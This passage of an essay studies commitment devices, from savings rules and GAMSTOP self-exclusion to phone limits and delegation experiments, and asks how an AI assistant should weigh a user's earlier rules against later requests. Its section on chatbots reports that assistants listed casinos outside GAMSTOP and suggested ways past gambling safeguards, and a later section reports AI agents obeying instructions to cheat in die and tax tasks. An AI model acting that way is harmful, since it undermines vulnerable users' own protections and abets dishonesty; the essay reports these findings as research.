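On payday, spending the $100 feels worth 100 to Joan and saving it feels worth 91, so she cancels the transfer. If canceling didn't get her the money until Saturday, the spending would also be in the future, and β would reduce its value to 70. Saving would still feel worth 91, so she would leave the transfer alone, as she had wanted to on Sunday. The delay restores her earlier ranking without charging her a fee or preventing her from canceling.

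With a delay, the assistant also doesn't have to judge Joan's reasons. If her rent has gone up and having the money on Saturday would be worth 200, she compares 140 with 91 and asks for it. She still asks for money for the rent, but no longer for the jacket. This works only if the landlord can wait a day. The delay also applies to correcting mistakes, so if the assistant has mistaken an expenses refund for a second payday, Joan will be $100 short until Saturday.

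The right length for a waiting period depends on how long the temptation lasts. The β-δ model doesn't determine that length, because it treats "now" as a single period of unspecified length. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) argue in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that even a short delay can work if temptation fades quickly, since a person deciding about a few minutes from now is already less tempted. *Just One More Clip*, a theoretical paper about short videos, describes how self-control can get worse when each decision covers less time than the temptation lasts, because someone who decides clip by clip is always deciding about something that tempts her now. A two-minute wait may outlast an urge to check Instagram, but the urge to bet on a football match could last the two hours someone spends watching it.

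Delays do less to counter projection bias. In the middle of the match, Joan may assume that she will want to bet just as much tomorrow and ask for her betting rule to end then. If the rule ends automatically a day later, it ends whether or not she still wants it to. Asking her to confirm at the end of the wait would let her decide again when she is calmer, though people with good reasons for ending a rule would have to take an extra step.

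One reason to let people tighten a rule at once is that present bias rarely pushes them to do it. Someone who bars herself from betting tonight gives up something now for a benefit later. If that turns out to be a mistake, she can bet another evening, but she can't undo a lost bet. People also tighten rules when their emotions are strong, though, such as an hour after a heavy loss. If they make a rule too strict and have to wait a day to loosen it, the mistake lasts a day. A longer wait can make it more harmful.

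One-way rules also require everyone to agree on which changes make a setting stricter. A £20 limit is plainly stricter than a £50 one, but instructions in ordinary language are harder to rank. If Joan exempts her probability course from her betting rule, she loosens the wording but is probably just correcting it. If she raises her charity rule from 2% to 3%, the rule becomes stricter but leaves less for her savings.

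### A register with no early exit

Britain has a national register, GAMSTOP, for people who want online gambling companies to turn them away. It has operated since April 2018, and all gambling businesses must take part, according to the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP*. The Commission, which regulates the industry, has taken action against several businesses that failed to use it.

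To join GAMSTOP, a person enters her details online, chooses a minimum period and has her identity verified, which takes a few minutes, according to GAMSTOP's *History*. She then can't gamble with any online company licensed in Great Britain. GAMSTOP's *Before You Start* says she has to contact the companies herself to recover money left in her accounts. Companies update their lists of excluded customers every 24 hours, so some may not block her immediately.

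She can choose six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal, which was added in December 2024 according to GAMSTOP's *Can I self exclude for more than five years?* GAMSTOP doesn't end an exclusion early. The Green Bank's locked savings account made exceptions for medical emergencies, but an emergency is unlikely to require online gambling, so a person loses less by giving up flexibility here.

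Lengthening an exclusion is much easier. According to GAMSTOP's *How do I add another exclusion?*, a user can add a longer period at any time, or one of any length in the last month. She can turn on automatic renewal at any time during a five-year exclusion but can turn it off only in the last six months. If she decides in the second year that she no longer needs automatic renewal, she must remember to turn it off in the fifth, or she will be excluded for five more years.

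When the minimum period ends, the exclusion continues for another seven years unless she asks to remove it. According to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*, she does this by getting a verification code from her account and phoning between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. The call is meant to make sure she is comfortable with her decision. She then has a 24-hour cooling-off period, and GAMSTOP's *I have removed my exclusion. Why can't I gamble?* warns that some companies may keep their own blocks in place after that.

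According to GAMSTOP's *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?*, the service doesn't contact people when their minimum period ends. This avoids reminding someone about gambling when she may have stopped thinking about it. If she does nothing, she stays excluded, as workers in automatic savings plans kept saving if they did nothing. She also can't end the exclusion on impulse at midnight, because the phone line is closed.

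The rules are harder on someone who chose five years at a bad moment and would have been content with one. Signing up takes minutes, and she may have thought about it for little longer, but she can't change her choice until the five years are over.

### Lowering and raising a deposit limit

People who want to gamble less without stopping can set a deposit limit, a cap on how much they can pay into a gambling account over a given period. Since October 31, 2025, British gambling companies have had to act immediately on requests to lower a limit, according to the trade publication SBC News (2025). They must also encourage customers to set a limit before their first deposit and remind them every six months to review it. The law firm Wiggin adds that customers must be able to type in their own figure, so companies can't offer only high limits.

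Raising a deposit limit takes longer than lowering one. Under the Gambling Commission's technical standards, a customer who has reached her limit can't deposit more until the period restarts or she raises the limit, and increases are subject to a 24-hour cooling-off period. This version of the rules took effect on September 30, 2026, after the regulator postponed it by three months, according to SBC News' *Commission pushes back deposit limit deadline in midst of UK affordability debate* (2026).

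According to the Gambling Commission's summary, the new rules also reserve the term "deposit limit" for a gross limit, which counts everything a customer pays in. If the limit subtracted withdrawals, withdrawing £50 would let her deposit another £50.

Under the British rule, if a customer sets two limits, the stricter one always applies. With a daily limit of £10 and a weekly limit of £100, she can deposit at most £10 a day, or £70 a week. A generous weekly limit set on Friday can't undo a daily limit set on Monday, whereas under OpenAI's Model Spec the later instruction takes priority.

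Every customer who sets a deposit limit automatically gets the waiting period too. This helps naive users, who wouldn't have chosen one. The protection is incomplete, though, because these limits apply only to a customer's account with one company. If she reaches her limit there, she may be able to deposit with a competitor.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

The effect of self-exclusion on how much people gamble is harder to measure. People who join a register have already decided to stop, often at a low point, and many would have cut back for a while without it. Comparing them with other gamblers, or with their own worst month, counts that improvement as an effect of the register. Random assignment would help, but researchers would struggle to justify refusing a block to half the people who asked for one.

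Many studies also rely on people to report how much they gamble. Someone who has started gambling again may understate it or stop answering the researchers. Company records avoid this problem but cover only the companies in the scheme, so a person who moves to an unlicensed site looks the same in them as one who has quit.

### Phone limits that start tomorrow

Phone limits are easier to study, because researchers can assign them at random and record use automatically. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app made for the study. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants together used for an average of 153 minutes a day each.

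A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app on their phones, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. When a user reached a limit, Phone Dashboard blocked the app. The researchers randomly assigned these users to five groups. Four could "snooze" a limit by asking for as many extra minutes as they wanted, which started after a wait of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on the group. The fifth couldn't snooze. In screenshots published by Allcott and colleagues, the message gives the length of the wait and a reminder that users can revise their limits, "effective tomorrow".

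Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) explained the reasoning in the plan they registered for *Digital Addiction* before seeing the results. A limit that starts tomorrow can't affect what a person does today, so her choice shows what she wants for the future. The snooze delay follows the same logic over a few minutes, and they varied it to help show how long temptation lasts.

| | Tightening takes effect | Loosening takes effect |
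|---|---|---|
| GAMSTOP | A longer period can be added at any time | After the minimum period, a phone call and 24 hours |
| British deposit limits | Immediately | After 24 hours |
| Phone Dashboard's daily limits | The next day | The next day |
| Phone Dashboard's snooze | Does not apply | After 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or never |

Tightening a daily limit in Phone Dashboard takes as long as loosening one, so the limits don't follow a one-way rule. The delay is a drawback for someone who wants to stop scrolling tonight, but it could also make a limit easier to accept, because agreeing to one doesn't restrict her that day. Save More Tomorrow used a similar delay to make saving more attractive.

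Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. At some point, 89% of the group set a limit below their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks, although nobody paid them to. In HabitLab, where new settings applied at once, Kovacs and colleagues found that most long-term users gradually moved to no intervention. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that the delay caused the different results.

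If participants had kept strictly to their limits, their use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day. It fell by only 22, mainly because people snoozed the limits. Some snoozes were probably lapses and others sensible exceptions, such as finishing a call for directions or a message to a relative, but the totals don't separate them. People shifted about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps on the phone, which they had been less likely to limit, much like gamblers who move to a site outside GAMSTOP.

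The experiment shows that limits reduced use, but not that waiting was the reason, because the 22 minutes is an average across all five versions, including the one with no snooze delay. Allcott and colleagues left the comparison between delays for a separate paper, and their 2026 brief still describes the right amount of friction as an open question. Softer limits can also reduce use. Hoong's *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media* reports a six-week experiment that encouraged some of its 629 participants to adopt a voluntary soft commitment device. Those who set limits used their phones significantly less.

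Guidance may have mattered as much as the delay. Participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment answered survey questions about how much they wanted to use each app and were then encouraged to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have achieved less. Before the experiment, only 5% of the people they surveyed used an app to limit their phone use. An assistant could give similar guidance, perhaps by asking Joan on a Sunday how much she wants to save and setting up the transfer when she answers.

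### How much people foresaw

Participants were better at predicting their own behavior than those in the earlier studies of tasks and gym attendance. Those who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. They made these predictions shortly after the researchers had told them their recent average. Allcott and colleagues estimate that temptation made an hour on the apps feel worth $1.09 more in the moment than it had in advance, and that people underestimated this effect by about a quarter.

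That awareness fits participants' interest in the limits. On average, those with access to the feature would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, but about 42% would give up nothing and 20% would give up more than $10.

The researchers also estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less each day. This reduction is about twice the effect of the limits because their model includes habit formation, in which using an app more today makes a person want it more tomorrow. They tested for habit formation by paying another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour of use they cut. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

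The limits' effect fell from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to 19 in the last week, although it should have grown if limits weaken a habit. People may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. Either explanation makes the 48-minute estimate less certain. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became prominent on these apps.

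If the habit results from phone use also hold for gambling, a few months of exclusion could weaken a person's desire to gamble, leaving her better able to decide whether to gamble when a fixed term ends than when it began. Evidence from phone use can't show whether this happens.

### Chatbots and a way around the block

AI assistants can make it easier to get around these restrictions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026) records an investigation, reported in March 2026, in which five chatbots (Meta AI, Grok, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT) pointed people to casinos operating illegally and told them how to get around safeguards for gamblers.

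Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* reports that ChatGPT listed casinos outside GAMSTOP for British users, though with a warning. In Greece, it promoted ten casinos that were all on the national regulator's blacklist. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* reports that only two of the five chatbots mentioned support services for gambling addiction, and that some suggested ways around checks meant to flag people gambling more than they could afford.

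Someone who asks a chatbot for casinos outside GAMSTOP comes close to disclosing a gambling problem. A researcher or journalist might ask for such a list, but an obvious reason to want one is having used GAMSTOP to block oneself from the casinos it covers. A search engine could also help the person get around that block, but a chatbot can save them the work of searching and comparing sites.

These results are from early-2026 chatbots, and newer models may answer differently. They also don't show what an assistant would do if a user like Joan had mentioned weeks earlier that she had given up betting. Testing that case would show more directly whether a disclosed problem affects later answers.

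If Joan's assistant follows her latest message, she can drop her betting rule and ask for a list of casinos in the same sentence. With a one-day notice period, she could still end the rule, but the assistant wouldn't find her a casino that night.

She would need a fixed term to make her commitment as firm as GAMSTOP's. Neither ChatGPT's custom instructions nor Claude's quiet hours provide one. Software outside the model could enforce a term by storing her rule with an end date, refusing edits until then, and giving the rule priority over anything she types.

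It would be harder to make such a rule apply to every assistant. GAMSTOP covers every licensed online gambling company because the regulator requires them to take part, and it verifies people's identities so that companies can recognize them. A rule in ChatGPT wouldn't apply in Gemini, and Joan might get around it by opening a second account. Extending the rule to every assistant would mean giving them all proof of who she is and telling them she has a gambling problem.

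If Joan lived in Britain, her assistant might help her more by guiding her through GAMSTOP's short registration. It could then treat her exclusion as a standing instruction with the same end date and refuse to look for casinos outside the scheme until that date. It would need a record of her registration, so the best time to set this up would be the day she joined.

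## Choices made for the benefit of others

Joan's savings and betting rules protect her from herself, but her charity rule benefits other people. If she cancels the donation on the first of the month, she keeps money that would have gone to strangers. Most of the evidence on whether such generosity lasts comes from experiments in which people program a delegate to share, contribute or report on their behalf. Two of those experiments also let people change the program.

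### Deciding before the car stops

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people program a vehicle to be more cooperative than they are when driving it themselves. Earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect that acting through a machine might make people more selfish, according to *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies.

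Researchers ran five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, and most of the experiments simulated a car journey. When the car stopped, participants could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the environment. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played with three other people and faced the choice ten times. Half decided at each stop, and half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off more often, however selfish or selfless they considered themselves.

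De Melo and his coauthors think that programming makes short-term rewards less noticeable. A person planning a journey isn't yet uncomfortable, much as on Sunday Joan isn't yet looking at a jacket.

If that is right, people might be just as considerate when they know they can change the program later. The third experiment tested this by letting participants reprogram their cars during the journey. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that they still cooperated more than drivers did, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on making the first choice binding. However, the car was simulated and participants didn't feel any heat. Average cooperation could also have stayed high because few people reprogrammed their cars.

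Having a machine may not matter much either. In another study by de Melo, people behaved just as fairly when they only stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation, with no mention of programming an agent. If so, Joan might get the same benefit from writing her charity rule in a notebook, though she would have to send the money herself.

### Delegates in a shared gamble

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game with more at stake than leaving the air conditioning off. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pot. If the pot reaches 120 by the end, all the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. Nobody gets a contribution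 back, so each player would like the others to fill the pot.

Some participants played by hand. Others programmed a delegate before the game and couldn't change it afterwards. They chose its opening contribution and how it should respond when the rest of the group gave more than, less than or exactly a certain amount. Seven of the 8 groups with customized delegates reached the target (87.5%), compared with 8 of the 12 groups that played by hand (66.7%). Groups whose members picked a ready-made delegate from a menu of five did about as well as those with customized delegates (13 of 15, or 86.7%).

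The numbers are small enough that one more failure among the customized groups would have cut their success rate to 75%. The groups that played by hand also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two conditions.

The game measures prudence at least as much as generosity. If everyone contributes half of their money, each player is sure to keep 20 units. If nobody contributes, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Delegates may therefore have helped people stick to a sensible plan without making them more generous. Most participants said they would rather play without a delegate next time.

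### A surprise second game

In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) asked whether delegates still work as commitment devices when people can revise them. They recruited 460 people online, put them in groups of four, and gave each group a target of 80 coins. Each player again started with 40 coins, worth £4.

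This time a group that missed the target had only a 50% chance of losing its money. If everyone contributed 20 coins, each player kept 20. If nobody contributed, each had an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. A group could therefore reasonably have given up on the target and stopped contributing.

Participants who delegated filled in a table before the game. They chose an opening contribution, a response to each amount the others might give on average, and the pot size at which the delegate would switch to a second set of responses. Only 16 of the 284 delegates would have given the same amount whatever the others did.

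After the first game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game with the same group. Participants first saw how much each member had earned. Those with delegates also saw how the others had programmed theirs, and they could then reprogram their own.

In one version of the game, players could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per round. The target was 80 coins, and any coins above it were wasted. Delegating groups contributed 91.78 coins on average in the first game and 79.85 in the second, after people had a chance to revise their choices. This 13% cut looks more like a repair than erosion, because it brought the average almost exactly to the target. Joan would be making the same kind of repair if she stopped her assistant from saving $100 twice.

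The changes in individual contributions support this reading. Among players who delegated, those whose group had failed contributed more the second time, while those whose group had succeeded contributed less. If people had mainly wanted an excuse to stop giving, they could have used the failure of the first game.

Chance could account for some of this pattern. Groups that fail have unusually low totals, so their next total will tend to be closer to average whatever the players intend. Delegating players also had better information than the others. Someone who sees that a partner's delegate was merely badly set up has less reason to feel cheated.

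Groups that played by hand seemed to react differently to failure. Those that had missed the target in the first game contributed less in the second than those that had reached it. Terrucha and colleagues suspect that players felt betrayed, but only 7 groups that played by hand had missed the target, so this contrast may not hold up.

Delegating groups sometimes missed the target despite good intentions. In the other version of the game, players could give any whole number of coins from 0 to 4. In that version, delegating groups contributed about as much as groups that played by hand, but only around half of them reached the target, compared with 91% of groups that played by hand. The delegating groups' totals varied much more, so an average near 80 left many of them short. If a group playing by hand needs three more coins in the last round, someone can see that and pay, whereas a delegate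 follows its table.

Players without delegates were the freest to revise their choices, since they could change course every round. With five options, they succeeded 91% of the time in both games. With three options, many seemed to give up on the target in the second game. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the finer options let a less generous player give 1 coin instead of nothing, which annoys the others less. Similarly, if Joan's assistant offered to cut her donation to 1% as readily as to cancel it, her charity rule might survive expensive months in which she would otherwise have dropped it.

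Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that delegating works only if people keep thinking about how they have configured their delegates. His results support that claim with respect to precision. They can't show whether people would also keep thinking about their delegates once they felt the financial cost, because players could revise only between games. Each time, they programmed the delegate before playing and collected their earnings at the end, so the experiment compares two choices made in advance, like Joan's on a Sunday before payday.

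### When the interface hides the request

Instructions that people give in advance aren't always kinder or more honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls shown on a screen (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*). Participants could report whatever they liked and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting the true rolls would have paid 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would have paid 60.

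The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a program, using one of three interfaces.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

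A second experiment, in which people chose whether to delegate, produced similar figures. The 15% is a strict measure because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the pattern was similar when the researchers looked at the reported numbers themselves.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. A participant who writes rules has to specify that a 1 should become a 6. With the dial, she can ask for more profit without telling the program how to get it.

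The 75% figure doesn't fit well with the idea that planning ahead makes people behave better. Those who wrote rules also decided in advance, yet they were less honest than people who reported each roll as it came. The researchers hadn't predicted this. The effect of deciding early may depend on what is most vivid when people act. In a hot car, the heat is most vivid, so deciding early helps. With the die, the gain is a few cents, and the most vivid thing may be the lie itself, which a person reporting by hand has to tell again for every roll. If so, deciding in advance would lead to kinder choices when temptation is strongest at the time of acting, but less honest ones when conscience is strongest then.

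On the first of the month, Joan may feel the loss of the money and want to suspend her charity rule, or she may feel mean about keeping the money and leave the rule in place. The wording of her request could matter too. If she asked the assistant to "prioritize my own budget for a while" instead of "skip this month's donation," the effect might be the same, but she would never have to tell the assistant, or herself, that she was taking the money back from a charity.

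Instructions written in ordinary language seem to work more like explicit rules than like dials. When 390 people instructed an agent in their own words, they classed about 25% of their instructions as requests to cheat, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it.

Another experiment resembles Joan's rule more closely. Participants earned money and then had an agent report their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the reported amount, so participants could keep more by having the agent report less. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and an AI agent to declare 82.9%. That gap is small, but the agents differed much more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time across the die and tax tasks, even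 though obeying paid them more. AI agents obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies have since replaced all four with more capable models, which may refuse more often. Still, if Joan told a human bookkeeper to leave her bonus out when calculating the 2%, the bookkeeper might look doubtful, and an assistant that readily complies removes that small obstacle.

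Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* found that some people will spend extra time to share responsibility with an AI. Participants were given $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the decision, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did.

People chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the difference might reflect the kind of people who used it. But people with more concern for others were more likely to use it, and one would expect them to give more. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that ChatGPT made it easier for them to give less, because they could shift part of the blame to it. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

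Automation can also weaken reciprocity between people. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles that could get in each other's way. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way, while automatic steering kept them from developing the habit of taking turns. De Melo's participants also used automated cars, but they had to decide in advance how considerate the car should be. Drivers with automatic steering made no such choice before the car took over the maneuver.

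### When the good feeling arrives

Charities can also ask people to decide in advance, by requesting a gift that starts later. Anna Breman's *Give More Tomorrow* (2011) applied the logic of Save More Tomorrow to people who already gave every month. Charities asked them to raise their donations either immediately or after a delay, and donors agreed to larger increases when the start was delayed.

That result looks like present bias, but the formula doesn't always predict that Joan will break a promise to give. The prediction depends largely on when she gets any satisfaction from giving. Suppose she earns $4,000 a month, so her 2% is $80, and keeping the $80 would be worth 80 to her on the day it is due. Her β is still 0.7. A positive number in the table means she prefers to give.

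| When the satisfaction comes | At setup | On the day the donation is due |
|---|---|---|
| As the money leaves (worth 100) | 0.7 × (100 − 80) = 14 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Months later, when she reads what the charity did (worth 100) | 0.7 × (100 − 80) = 14 | 0.7 × 100 − 80 = −10 |
| As she makes the promise (worth 60) | 60 − 0.7 × 80 = 4 | −80 |

Present bias doesn't threaten the charity rule if giving feels good as the money leaves, because the cost and the reward arrive together. If the reward comes months later, Joan cancels on the day, as she does with the savings rule.

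If she enjoys only the promise, she also cancels, but it is harder to call this a lapse. If she had known a week earlier that she would be asked, she would have valued the whole arrangement at 0.7 × (60 − 80), or −14, and hoped to avoid the question. So the promise was the impulsive act, as it might be if she picked 2% while watching a television appeal. Canceling returns her to what she would have wanted beforehand, although the charity may by then be counting on the money.

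Breman's result fits either of the last two rows, since a delay makes the cost feel smaller whether the satisfaction comes with the promise or long afterwards. The economists James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia emphasize the reward for promising. In their account, a person who agrees to give gets the social benefit immediately, which helps explain why people give more when they can pay later.

Present bias may also differ between choices that affect only oneself and choices that affect others, a possibility that Felix Kölle and Lukas Wenner take up in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* The β of 0.7 that describes Joan's spending might therefore not describe her giving.

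The timing of Joan's changes could help an assistant tell what is tempting her. If she cuts the donation only on the day it is due and restores it a few days later, the money itself is probably tempting her. If she sets it up after an emotional appeal and cuts it the next quiet afternoon, the appeal may have tempted her into donating.

### Guilt and other people

The table leaves out how cancelling feels. Suppose Joan enjoyed only the promise, and that going back on it would cause her 85 units of guilt. That is more than the 80 she loses by paying, so she pays. She keeps the rule out of guilt, even though she would rather never have made it. A charity may be content with that, but a high rate of kept promises wouldn't show that donors were glad they had promised.

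People also care about how they look to others. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), Andreoni and Serra-Garcia studied pledges that donors could revoke without penalty, and found that thanking those who had pledged made them less likely to back out. A thank-you reminds the donor that someone is expecting the money but carries no penalty if she reneges, so in the terms used for savings accounts it is a soft commitment.

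An assistant may weaken both of these supports. A donor who has to phone the charity to cancel must explain herself to somebody who works there, but Joan can cancel by typing a sentence to the assistant, and nobody at the charity will know her reason. If she also feels that the assistant shares the blame, as Tontrup and Sprigman's results suggest some people might, she will feel less guilty. None of these experiments had people cancel a donation through an assistant, so how much this matters is a guess. Still, it seems the charity rule could erode even if Joan had no present bias.

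Other people's behavior matters most when several people are paying for the same thing. Suppose Joan and her sister have each told an assistant to send $50 a month toward their mother's heating. If her sister misses a payment, Joan may stop her own out of annoyance, much as some players seem to have given up after a failed game. In de Melo's fourth experiment, participants also adjusted their programs to how their counterparts had behaved. Such a change can be a considered response to new information or an angry reaction to what turns out to be a bank error.

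Joan could settle this in advance by making the instruction conditional, as nearly all the participants in the second-game experiment did. But if both sisters write "pay only if she paid last month", one failed transfer leaves them paying in alternate months, so their mother gets $50 a month instead of $100. If another transfer then fails, both payments stop for good, because each assistant pays only if the other paid the month before. The people who customized delegates in the 2022 experiment mostly avoided this problem. About 41% of them told the delegate to step in when the others gave too little, and only about 10% told it to give when the others were already giving. A similar rule for Joan might be to cover her sister's share for up to two months and let her know each time.

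## Whether the earlier or the later instruction should win

Suppose Joan writes her betting rule on a quiet Sunday: "Don't help me bet, even if I ask." On Wednesday, twenty minutes before a big match, she types, "Forget that rule. Who has the best odds on an away win?" Evidence from savings accounts and phone limits suggests which kinds of rule stay in force in situations like this, but it can't settle whether hers should.

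In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students in international relations much the same question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? They could follow his earlier order or the one he is shouting now. OpenAI's Model Spec would have a model follow the later of two messages from the same user. The shipmates could also ignore which order came first and ask how he came to give each one.

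### The case for Sunday

A traveler who expects to want the late movie normally asks for a hotel room with a television, but she might ask for a room without one for the same reason. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, uses this contrast to separate ordinary planning from self-command. The traveler who asks for no television has already considered her later wish and decided against it. Joan did the same on Sunday, so when she tells the assistant on Wednesday that she really wants to bet, she is expressing a wish she had already foreseen.

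Her judgment may not have changed. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* discusses people who still believe they should stay away from a former partner but can't rely on their willpower. If Joan would admit on Wednesday that betting is a bad idea, keeping the rule follows both her present judgment and her earlier one.

Schelling reports that Elster proposed another argument for deciding which self is authentic. Typically, one self plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which thinks only about the current episode. Deciding on the basis of this difference would favor Sunday.

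Schelling was less sure. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop, though he understands what will happen without the treatment. Schelling first thought it obvious that the sailors were right, since he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he noticed that he was in no danger of being burned when he approved of the burning. Joan's Sunday decision has a similar weakness, because giving up betting is easy on a day when she doesn't want to bet.

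He came to doubt there was a fact about whether the hour of pain was worth it, and decided he was just taking sides. "Both selves can be authentic," he writes of a patient who begs to die at night and is glad to be alive at noon. In that case, the helper has to be fair to two selves with opposite needs, and can't do that by identifying the real one.

Elster also had second thoughts, though mainly about politics. He had once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he moves closer to the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics only ever try to bind others. He finds the remark too stark, but points out that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. He doesn't retract the case for individual self-binding, but he adds that people sometimes commit themselves *to* anger to get their way, so a binding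 decision need not be a calm one.

Seip's remark also raises a fair question about who wanted a personal rule. Schelling took most seriously the objection that others could coerce people into "voluntary" restrictions. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilization. If assistants offered betting rules that nobody could lift, a lender or a spouse might insist that Joan adopt one, and the record would show only that she had asked for it.

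### The case for Wednesday

Joan has to sit through the match without a bet, and she may know things on Wednesday that she didn't know on Sunday. Schelling imagines someone who arranges to pay a penalty if he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well enjoy a cigarette. Joan's news could be more modest, such as that her colleagues have started a $2 office pool, which she never thought of as betting when she wrote the rule.

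The law mostly puts a person's current wishes ahead of their earlier ones. Schelling explains that in America a weight-loss camp can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even if she went there because she wanted to be kept from leaving.

Medical ethics usually favors the later decision too. *Consent in flux* considers people who agree in advance to have a brain implant removed, then want to keep it after living with it. It argues that this change is no reason to presume they have become less autonomous. Advance directives generally don't bind a competent patient who has changed her mind. Joan is sober on Wednesday and can explain what the odds mean, so she is competent by this standard.

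This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to the betting rule, for two reasons. First, the restriction affects Joan on Wednesday, but she bears any loss on Thursday, when it's too late to give the assistant a new instruction. Second, the legal and medical examples involve confining people or operating on them, while an assistant that won't look up odds leaves Joan free to look them up herself. A right to refuse confinement or surgery doesn't oblige anyone to help her bet.

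Schelling did not decide whether the law should enforce promises to oneself. He wanted cautious experiments and expected agreement to take years or generations. But he thought the dangers were smallest when enforcement didn't depend on the government, which is some encouragement for trying to enforce these promises through an assistant.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Psychiatry has faced this conflict in practice. Some people with bipolar or psychotic disorders write self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts, in which they consent in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse during an episode. A representative of the treatment team also signs. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study from Germany, patients can't revoke these directives in the circumstances they wrote them for.

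The effect of a self-binding directive depends on the country. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares three legal systems, of which only the Dutch explicitly provides for these directives. German law lets people accept or refuse treatments in advance, but treatment against a patient's current wishes must meet the general legal criteria, which she can't replace with her own. Under a model researchers have proposed for England and Wales, a patient could ask for an assessment when certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree to admit her.

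Under the Dutch safeguards, an independent physician must confirm that the patient has mental capacity when she writes the directive, meaning that she can make treatment decisions based on her own values. The directive must specify what should trigger treatment, what kind she wants, how long it may last and when the document expires. A second independent psychiatrist must also review the case, and a judge must authorize the treatment (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025, *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*). All this can take over four weeks, according to Scholten and colleagues, by which time a manic episode may have done the damage that the patient hoped to prevent.

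Critics object that the directives allow coercion. Clinicians might act on one too early, while the patient can still decide for herself, or relatives might pressure her into signing. She might also have changed her mind since signing. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and wants to abolish all involuntary treatment.

Many patients disagree with the committee. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, and 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. The researchers analyzed the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while 40% of the 65 opponents defended the validity of their thinking when unwell.

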